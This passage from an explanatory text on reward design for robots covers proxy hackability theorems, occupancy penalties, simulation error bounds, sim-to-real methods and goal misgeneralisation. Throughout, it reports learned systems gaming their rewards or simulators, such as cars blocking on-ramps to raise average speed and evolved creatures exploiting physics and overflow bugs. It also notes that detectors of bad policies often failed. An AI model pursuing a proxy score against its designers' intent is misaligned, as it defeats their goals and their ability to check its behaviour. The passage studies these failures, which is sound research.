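Since so many plausible rewards fail, it would help to know when a proxy can never mislead. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A policy's expected return is $J_1$ under the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and $J_2$ under the proxy. The proxy is unhackable if no change of policy that raises $J_2$ lowers $J_1$. A change that raises $J_2$ and leaves $J_1$ the same does not make the proxy hackable.

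Their main theorem shows that if the robot may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value. Writing a proxy with the same ranking is as hard as writing the true reward, and the robot can't learn anything from a proxy that values all policies equally.

The reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom was safe when the household robot either always cleaned a room or never did. It is no longer safe when the robot can clean a room with some probability. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, has an expected proxy return of 0.9 and an expected true return of 1.9. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets 1 on both. The second robot scores higher on the proxy, although the owner would choose the first.

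The general proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state. If we picture policies as points in a space of these frequencies, each reward function divides the space into flat, parallel layers of equal return. When the layers of two reward functions tilt differently, a small change in policy can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. Such a change is always possible from a random policy, because random policies allow small changes in every direction. For the same reason, the problem remains even if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

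The result changes if the robot chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, as long as the policies differ in what they do, every true reward then has at least one informative, unhackable proxy that does not simply reproduce its ranking of the policies. This is little help to a designer, who would need to know the true reward to find or check that proxy.

The theorem is less damning than it sounds, because a hackable proxy can still produce a decent result. The proxy reward for the attic and bedroom is hackable because it misorders some policies, but a robot that learns to maximise it will clean both rooms, giving the owner at least 2 out of a possible 3. The definition counts any reversal between two policies, however small, even if training would never lead from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is arguably too strict. They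 note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it matters little that the dishwashing reward would undervalue that.

The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, while a robot with continuously varying joints has infinitely many. This seems a weaker objection, since continuous movement gives a policy more room for small adjustments. A more important limitation is that the proof shows hacking is possible but not how often it happens. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so a flawed proxy quite often does no serious damage.

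The theorem rules out certifying a reward on the grounds that it is a simplified version of what the designer wants. Any assurance has to come from limiting the policies the robot can use, limiting how hard it optimises, or examining the policy it learns. Skalse and colleagues recommend training in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment.

### Staying where the proxy works

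Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with how designers choose a proxy. They argue that designers usually imagine some range of behaviour and write a reward that tracks the goal within it. They represent that range by a base policy $\pi_b$, such as ordinary human driving. A reward $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that the base policy produces:

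$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - J(\pi_b, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_b, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0$$

Here $J$ is a policy's discounted average reward per step, and $\sigma$ measures how much each reward varies under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" includes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed means shorter commutes. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps could not move. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a designer who checked the proxy against ordinary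 driving would have found nothing wrong.

This definition allows a proxy to be very wrong in situations that the base policy never reaches, and it excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. However, how it classifies a case depends on the choice of base policy. If the base policy is poor, a robot can outperform it and still behave in a way its designers would not endorse.

The definition leads to a remedy: improve the proxy score, but penalise the robot for moving into unfamiliar situations. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that it spends in each state taking each action. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_b)$ measures how far this distribution has moved from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

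$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_b)}\right)$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward, and the right side is its guaranteed minimum. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy score has risen by one standard deviation. With a divergence of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the minimum is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

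The researchers train a second neural network to distinguish the robot's current states and actions from those of the base policy. They use its output to estimate the divergence between the two, and subtract more reward where the estimate is larger.

Penalising only unfamiliar actions would be simpler, and developers of language models already do something similar, but small changes in action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy reward prioritised the cost of insulin, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

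Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in five settings. Besides traffic and diabetes, they used a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The tomato robot's proxy gave extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered. In the fifth setting, a language model learned from a small reward model that stood in for a larger one. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

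| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty on actions | Proxy with penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as penalty on actions | not tested |

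Both penalty columns use the chi-squared divergence. Optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time, including for the language model. The occupancy penalty always did better than the base policy. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, it closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it closed only 11%.

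These results are for the best penalty weight the researchers tried, judged by the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy cannot choose the weight that way. The theory gives a formula for the weight, $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but it requires the proxy's correlation with the true reward. A designer might estimate this correlation by asking people to rate samples of the base policy's behaviour. The occupancy penalty also worked over a wider range of weights than the penalty on actions, so its weight can be chosen less precisely.

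For robots, the base policy is the harder requirement to meet. Engineers can record human drivers, but a legged robot learning to walk from scratch has no competent behaviour to stay close to. The penalty also applies to unfamiliar behaviour whether or not it is bad. If the base policy never reversed at an intersection, the guarantee would not cover the car that backed up to let a human driver go first, and the penalty would discourage the car from doing so.

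## How do errors in the model of the world and its people change what the robot learns?

Even a reward that states exactly what the designer wants can produce bad behaviour if the simulator is wrong, as it was for the delivery robot on the wet floor. That simulator had one error, but most have many, some making a behaviour look better than it is and others making it look worse. These errors don't cancel out, because training keeps whatever scores highest in simulation and so is more likely to keep a behaviour whose score an error has inflated.

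Suppose a robot has one familiar way of doing a task, which the simulator correctly scores at 5, and ten unfamiliar ways, each really worth 3. The simulator's score for each unfamiliar way is independently 3 points too high or 3 points too low, with equal probability, so each scores 6 or 0. Although these errors average zero, there is a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) that at least one of the ten scores 6, in which case the robot chooses it and gets 3 instead of 5. With only one unfamiliar option, the chance would be 50%. An optimiser that tries more behaviours is therefore more likely to settle on one that the simulator scores too highly.

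Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If a good behaviour scores worse in the simulator than it would in the real world, the robot drops it and the designers never find out that it would have worked.

### The simulation lemma

A result that Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, the simulation lemma, limits how far a simulated score can be from the real one. It compares a policy's expected return from state $s$ in the real world, $V^\pi(s)$, with its expected return in the simulator, $\hat V^\pi(s)$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1:

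$$\big|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the expected reward, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest total error in the next-state probabilities from any state, where the total is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities. At each step, the simulator puts at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states, so $\epsilon_T = 0.02$ means that it misplaces up to 1%.

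Reward errors can distort the robot's estimate of its long-term reward in proportion to the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and transition errors can distort it in proportion to the horizon squared. The square arises because a wrong transition can happen at any step within the horizon and can lose the robot all the reward it would have received afterwards, whereas a wrong reward does not affect the next step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less severe than transition errors.

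Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays on its feet. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it falls with probability 0.01 at each step and earns nothing after that. Then $\epsilon_R = 0$ and $\epsilon_T = 0.02$.

| Discount factor | Horizon (steps) | Return in simulator | Real return | Overestimate | Limit from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
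| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 | 9,990 |

The same 1% error takes away 8% of the promised return over 10 steps, half of it over 100 steps and 91% over 1,000.

In the last row, the lemma's limit is ten times the largest possible return. The lemma adds a fresh error at every step, even after the simulated and real robots have nothing left in common. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions of states still overlap, and obtain

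$$\big|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

This limit equals the overestimate in every row of the table. They use essentially the same example to prove that no smaller limit is possible if we know only the sizes of the errors.

So far the policy has been fixed. If the robot learns the policy $\hat\pi$ that is best in the simulator, its real loss compared with the truly best policy $\pi^*$ splits into three parts:

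$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \big(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\big)$$

The middle part cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the simulator. The first part is how much the simulator underestimates the value of the policy that is truly best, and the last is how much it overestimates the value of $\hat\pi$. Each can be as large as the limit above, so the guaranteed limit on the total loss is twice as large. With a 1% error and a discount factor of 0.99, it allows a loss of 99.5 out of a possible 100.

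Real robots usually do better than the bound, since it assumes the worst error at every step and no chance to recover. The survey also gives a version of the bound that measures the simulator's error only on data from one policy and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from that one. A simulator fitted to recordings of cautious walking may be accurate for that kind of walking, but training can move the robot away from it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to stop refining the bound and instead change how the simulator learns.

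### Exploits that expose the simulator

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best-scoring designs with random changes. These algorithms differ from reinforcement learning, but they also keep whatever scores well.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks to swim. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, with errors that were negligible for ordinary movement but accumulated for fast movement. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Creatures evolved to jump knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

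To save computing time, the simulator used by Cheney and colleagues took longer time steps for soft robots with fewer cells. The undersides of these small robots could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor. Evolution therefore reduced the robots to a few cells.

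In a 1997 project, Feldt searched for ways to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but almost at once got nearly perfect scores. Some solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the program recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot, so braking that would have been disastrous was scored as perfectly gentle.

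Faults in the physics need a different repair from faults in the score. When Sims rewarded speed over land, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Real tall objects fall too, so correcting the physics would not have helped, and he had to change how he measured speed. For the vibrating robots, where the physics was at fault, the researchers added damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

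These cases were easy to catch because the movements looked absurd or the scores were suspiciously good. But a simulated motor that is 10% too strong would produce a plausible jump that fails only on the real robot. Lehman and colleagues chose anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so we can't use the collection to estimate how common exploits are.

Training on real hardware avoids simulator bugs, but the result can still depend on the training conditions. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to distinguish two signals. The circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip.

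### Varying the simulated physics

One remedy is domain randomisation, or training in many slightly different simulators. At the start of each run, the program draws quantities such as friction, mass, motor strength and sensor delay from ranges the designers chose. The robot learns the policy with the best average return across the draws, so it gains little from a trick that works only at one exact friction value.

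Randomising motor strength in the simulator can make a robot more cautious. Suppose a robot can jump a ditch, which earns 10 if it lands and 0 if it falls in, or walk round for 6. The jump needs motors with at least 100% of their rated strength. If the simulator draws strengths evenly between 80% and 120%, the jump fails half the time and earns 5 on average, so the robot learns to walk round. If the real motors have 105% of their rated strength, the robot loses 4 points by walking, because the jump would have succeeded. If they have 95%, walking is the better choice, and a robot trained in a simulator fixed at 105% would have jumped and fallen in.

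A policy that estimates the robot's strength from its recent movements does better, averaging 8, because it jumps when the robot is strong enough and otherwise walks round. The A1 robot had a module that estimated friction and load for the same purpose. However, randomisation covers only what the designers thought to vary, which is why agents could still ride boxes in hide-and-seek.

### Learning how the motors behave

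The alternative is to make the simulator more accurate. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Standard physics describes its rigid limbs well. Its 12 motors are harder to model because each drives its joint through a spring, and several layers of software delay the commands. The researchers judged the existing formula-based model of these motors too inaccurate for training.

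They first measured the robot's physical parameters and estimated the measurements' uncertainty. They then recorded the real motors at work and trained a neural network to predict the torque resulting from a series of commands. This network replaced the motor formulas in an otherwise conventional simulator, in which the robot learned by reinforcement learning. Finally, they ran the learned policy directly on the robot. The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and no training session took more than 11 hours on one personal computer.

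On the physical robot, the average speed was within 2.2% of the command, an error only 1.1 percentage points higher than in simulation. The learned policy had a smaller speed error than ANYmal's best previous controller on the same series of commands (0.143 against 0.231 metres per second) and used less mechanical power (78 watts against 97). Other policies broke the robot's speed record by 25% and got it back on its feet after a fall. A trot emerged although nobody had specified a gait.

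The method needs good data from the motors. ANYmal can measure its joint torques accurately, but Hwangbo and colleagues note that the design that allows this adds cost and reduces power. Many widely used robots lack such measurements. The network also took up about half of the simulator's running time, and it corrects only the motors, so errors in simulating how feet meet the ground remain. The researchers observe that engineers usually combine better simulation with randomisation, because improving the simulation is laborious and often impossible to complete, while randomisation can reduce performance.

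### Correcting the simulator from real runs

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared the simulator with whole movements of a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, so they did not need to measure torques. They extracted athletic movements from videos of people and trained policies in simulation to copy them, with some randomisation of the physics. They then ran these policies on the real robot and tracked its body with motion capture.

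When they replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, the simulated robot ended up somewhere else. They trained a second policy to remove this discrepancy by adjusting the actions. If $f^{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator, $a_t$ the action and $\Delta a_t$ the adjustment, the corrected simulator is

$$s_{t+1} = f^{\text{sim}}(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta a_t)$$

The second policy was rewarded for bringing the next simulated state close to the recorded one and penalized for large adjustments. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, it learns to weaken the commands to the legs, so a jump that fails in reality also fails in simulation. The researchers then froze the second policy, trained the original policies further in the corrected simulator, and put them back on the robot without the adjustments.

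They first tested the idea with two simulators, treating IsaacSim as reality and IsaacGym as the simulator to correct. The table gives the average error in body position, in millimetres, after replaying the same actions for different lengths of time.

| Length of replay | No correction | Tuned physical parameters | Learned correction to states | Learned correction to actions (ASAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
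| 0.25 s | 19.5 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 s | 33.3 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 26.8 |
| 1 s | 80.8 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 37.9 |

The correction does not reduce the error over a quarter of a second, but halves it over a full second. This is the compounding that the simulation lemma describes, and a check of single-step accuracy could easily miss it.

A model that predicts recordings well can still be poor for training policies. The learned correction to states gave the smallest error in body posture after one second, slightly smaller than ASAP's. Yet policies trained with it completed only 67% of the hardest movements in IsaacSim, while policies trained with no correction completed all of them. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. During training, a policy reaches states that the recordings do not cover, and the correction can be badly wrong in those states.

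On the real robot, the average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick. It fell from 159 to 112 mm for a balancing celebration copied from the basketball player LeBron James, a movement that was not in the data used to learn the correction. Measured relative to the robot's trunk, the two errors fell by 8% and 14%. The paper's conclusion claims reductions of up to 52.7% for transfer to the real world, which is well above any of these position results.

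The researchers also tested whether random disturbances would work as well as the learned correction. In a transfer between simulators, further training with random noise on the actions helped, but even at the best noise level the error was at least 150 mm, compared with 126 mm with the learned correction. The mismatch was largest at the ankles and knees and differed between left and right, a pattern that uniform noise cannot reproduce.

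Recording the real runs damaged two G1 robots, because athletic movements overheat the motors. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, so the researchers corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. The method also needs a motion-capture system, which rules out collecting data in most places where a humanoid might work.

### People as part of the dynamics

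People near the robot also affect what happens next, so the dynamics model has to include them, and it can be wrong about them too. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Anca Dragan*, Dragan describes cars that fail to merge onto a motorway because they predict that the traffic will keep coming whatever they do, and so never find a gap. Drivers may in fact slow down if the car starts to edge in. She compares people to a robot's unmotorised joints, which the robot can still move indirectly by moving its other joints.

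The car that backed up at an intersection came from a planner built on this idea. Sadigh, Sastry, Seshia and Dragan published it in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). Let $x$ be the current state, $u_R$ the car's plan for the next few steps and $u_H$ the human driver's actions. The planner solves one optimisation inside another:

$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

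$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\big)$$

The first line gives the driver's best response under their own reward, $R_H$, and the second gives the plan that earns the car the most reward, $R_R$, given that response.

Suppose that going first is worth 3 to the human driver, minus a risk of 4 if the car is waiting at the line or 1 if it has backed away, and that waiting is worth 0. The driver therefore waits if the car stays put (3 − 4 = −1) and goes if it reverses (3 − 1 = 2). The car earns 5 if the driver goes first and loses 1 for reversing, so reversing is worth 4 and staying put is worth 0. If the car's model wrongly predicted that the driver would wait either way, the car would value reversing at −1 and stay put, so neither would move.

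The nested model also makes a dangerous error, because it assumes that the other driver always makes the best response and so always brakes in time. Suppose that cutting in gains the car 2 points and a collision loses it 100. The model predicts a gain of 2 every time. If one driver in twenty is not looking, the real average is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1, and cutting in stops being worthwhile once about 2% of drivers fail to brake. The planner would still cut in, because it maximises the score its model predicts even where the model is wrong, as Sims's creatures did when they twitched.

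Dragan describes a partial remedy in the interview. A car that is unsure how someone drives can nudge towards their lane and check whether they slow down before it commits to changing lanes. This probing emerged once the planner took account of what the car could learn from the driver's reaction, and she and her colleagues did not script it.

Designers have good reason to endorse the car that backs up at an empty intersection, since the manoeuvre does what they asked for. The case for endorsing it would disappear if the model left out a cyclist behind the car. The higher reward in the driving-simulator study supports the model of the driver but does not establish that people approved of being steered. The same planner, if rewarded for the car's own progress, could also make other drivers brake to let the car through. Designers who accept the reversing car would therefore still have to judge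 the planner's behaviour in other situations separately.

### Partners who have never met a person

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied what happens when the robot's model of people is a copy of itself. They used a simplified version of the game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for 20 points. Game-playing programs often train against copies of themselves. In a competitive game, a human who plays worse than the copy only helps the program win. But in the paper's example of a cooperative game, the program expects its partner to choose well and to earn 8, and when the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

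For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people. They split the recordings in two and trained a model on each half to imitate human play. They then used reinforcement learning to train a cook to work with the first model, treating that model's choices as part of the environment's dynamics. The second model stood in for a new human partner in the tests.

Cooks trained with copies of themselves scored very well together. When paired with the stand-in for a human, they struggled to match a cook that only imitated people, while the cook trained on human data did better than both. The same pattern appeared less strongly with real people. The imitation model predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the stand-in, so even a poor model of people was more useful than assuming that people play like the program.

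A poor model can also do harm if the program relies on it completely. When the researchers gave an imitation to a planner that treated the imitation's predictions as exact, the planner sometimes got stuck and did much worse than with the correct model. Dragan says in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that if designers fit a model of people to data and train a robot against it, the robot tends to reach situations outside the data, where the model is useless. She suggests assuming that people have goals, which narrows down what they might do in situations the data doesn't cover.

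Later researchers varied the simulated partners, much as domain randomisation varies the physics, and had to decide what to vary. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook trained with a range of skilled partners that all tried to maximise the game's score. When paired with a person who wanted to make tomato soup, the cook added onions, producing worthless mixed soups. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a cook with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in one kitchen, this cook was the only one of four programs to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human.

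People also adapt to the robot, within limits. Shih, Sawhney and Sadigh reported at the RSS workshop in 2020 that people adapted faster to programs whose conventions they could explain, and could not adapt to convoluted ones.

### Drivers who adapt to the car

In Overcooked, the researchers could record people before training the program. Melman and colleagues point out that such recordings are not enough when people change their behaviour because of the robot, as when drivers began to speed once they had steering support. They argue that better reward functions cannot guarantee that a driver and a partly automated car will behave well together.

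They argue that no reward will match every driver in all conditions, and that a reward for the driver and car together may not measure how much of the driving each one does. Suppose the reward scores how well the car stays in its lane. A driver who feels supported starts to take more risks, the car responds with more support, and the driver does less. The score could be the same whether the driver supplies 70% of the steering or 10%. The difference matters when the car reaches a road that its automation cannot handle and a driver who has stopped paying attention has to take over.

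This is arguably an error in the dynamics model, which a designer could correct. If the simulated driver relaxed as support increased, and the simulation included roads that the automation cannot handle, a reward for safe driving would penalise too much support. One of Melman and colleagues' proposals, to build driver adaptation into the design, is close to this. Their argument is therefore strongest against tuning the reward while keeping the driver model fixed.

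The correction is hard to make because drivers adapt to the particular system, and nobody can record that adaptation until the system exists. Each change to the car can change how people drive again and make the earlier recordings out of date. Melman and colleagues therefore also want drivers to be able to notice and correct a mismatch. They favour shared steering, in which the driver and the car both apply force to the wheel, so the driver can feel a disagreement and push back. They report that test-track studies supported combining this with better driver models over using either alone, but their short paper gives no figures.

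## Why is it not enough to test an objective once?

Designers usually check a reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. If the robot behaves well, this shows that one algorithm, from one random start, found a policy that worked in the conditions they tried, but not that the reward is sound. In the reward design problem, a reward's grade is an average over many environments, and a single test supplies only one of the grades in that average. It gives even less information about how another algorithm would behave, or about what would happen if the world changed after the test.

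### A correct reward can teach the wrong aim

In the video game CoinRun, a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward contained no mistake. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

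They call this goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions the agent keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were optimising a different reward function. Write $R$ for the reward for reaching the coin and $R'$ for an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. If the two give the same total along every trajectory that is possible in the training levels, then

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi, R) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi, R') \quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

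and nothing in the training scores can favour one aim over the other. Which one the agent learns depends on what its network and algorithm pick up more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect that to be whichever aim depends on simpler features or brings more frequent reward.

A robot trained to reach a charging dock could learn to go to the north wall instead if the dock stood there in every training room. In a room with the dock on the south side, it might still avoid all the furniture but park at the north wall. A single test with the dock somewhere else could expose the problem, because the robot's score would drop. Its designers would not find it by rereading the reward function or running a thousand more tests in the original rooms.

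The formal definition separates this failure from plain incompetence by comparing two explanations of the trajectory $\tau$ that the agent produces in the new conditions:

$$\sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left side is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over candidate rewards with prior weights $\eta(R)$. The right side is the trajectory's probability under unoptimised policies $d$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and the left side is larger on average. The researchers calculated these sums only for a small grid world. In the games, they inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour, which can fit several goals. The CoinRun agent, for example, could have been running towards a tall wall or just running to the right, and further experiments favoured the second explanation.

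Features other than position can also mislead an agent. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

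A program generates CoinRun's levels, so they already had plenty of variety, but not in the position of the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure in an agent trained on 100,000 of these levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent did much better with coins in new positions. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But a maze agent that had to find a piece of cheese kept relying on the cheese's usual corner until the training positions covered quite a large area. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks, and, as with randomised physics, designers can vary only what they think of.

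An agent can also pass by accident. One that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues used the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin as a baseline. The standard agent in *CoinRun* did 3.63% better than its baseline, but plausibly only because it had learned to survive, since it still ran past coins. A second agent, which kept learning in the test levels without reward, did go for the coin. That approach needs experience of the new conditions, which designers may not have before they release a robot.

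### How much 300 successful runs can rule out

Even when the tests include the right conditions, they can miss a rare failure. Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the other runs. It then gets through $n$ runs without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

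If a robot completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/300}$, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such 300-run tests would include at least one failure. A delivery robot that makes 200 trips a day could pass this test and still fail about twice a day.

If a robot completes $n$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly $3/n$ for large $n$. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. One successful run gives a bound of 95%, which is almost no information. Even a test of 300 runs will usually miss a rare fault, since a policy that fails once in a thousand runs has a 74% chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

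The calculation assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of the robot's future work. If 2% of real trips involve conditions that the tests left out, and the robot might fail on all of them, the bound rises from 1% to about 3%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the designers make 30 trips in each of ten buildings, and whether the robot fails depends entirely on the building. The 300 trips then amount to only ten independent tests, and the bound is 26%. Simulated runs are much cheaper, but they only bound the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the real rate if the simulator's physics is wrong.

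Designers can search for environments where a reward fails instead of waiting to encounter one, and they can run some checks without training a policy. The bound also applies only to one fixed policy, so if designers retrain the robot, they need new test runs even if the reward has not changed.

### When the learner becomes more capable

A designer might test a reward with a small network, see good behaviour, and then train a larger network on it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how this can go wrong. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. For each proxy, they also wrote a true reward, used only for grading. They then varied network size by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

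| Setting | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall as the network grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Weight on health too small | No |
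| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth flying too small | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Yes, without a sudden drop |

The cars that blocked the on-ramp to raise average speed came from these experiments. Smaller networks trained on the same reward merged normally, which slowed the other cars a little. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone drives at 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stays stopped on the ramp while the others drive at 20, the average across all 21 cars is 400/21, or about 19. Blocking raises the average speed by only 6%, but the waiting car never arrives. The reward presumably favoured blocking all along, and the smaller networks had not learned to do it.

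This also suggests why the true reward can drop suddenly. A car either merges or does not, so a learner that finds the second strategy changes its behaviour all at once. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions and warn that designers cannot rely on extrapolating from weaker learners. A designer who tested a series of small networks might see the true reward hold steady across all of them, then drop in the network they released.

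Finer control and longer training can also lower the true reward, even when a larger network does not. In the traffic task, letting the cars control their acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In Riverraid, enlarging the network did no harm under the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying. With longer training, however, the true reward rose and then fell, so a designer who stopped training early would have approved that proxy.

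Comparing the two rewards on recorded behaviour would not have given a reliable warning either. In most of the settings, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, even where optimising the proxy did damage. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far their actions departed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector they report did poorly on at least one of five tasks, where it had less than a 60% chance, compared with 50% for guessing, of rating a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one.

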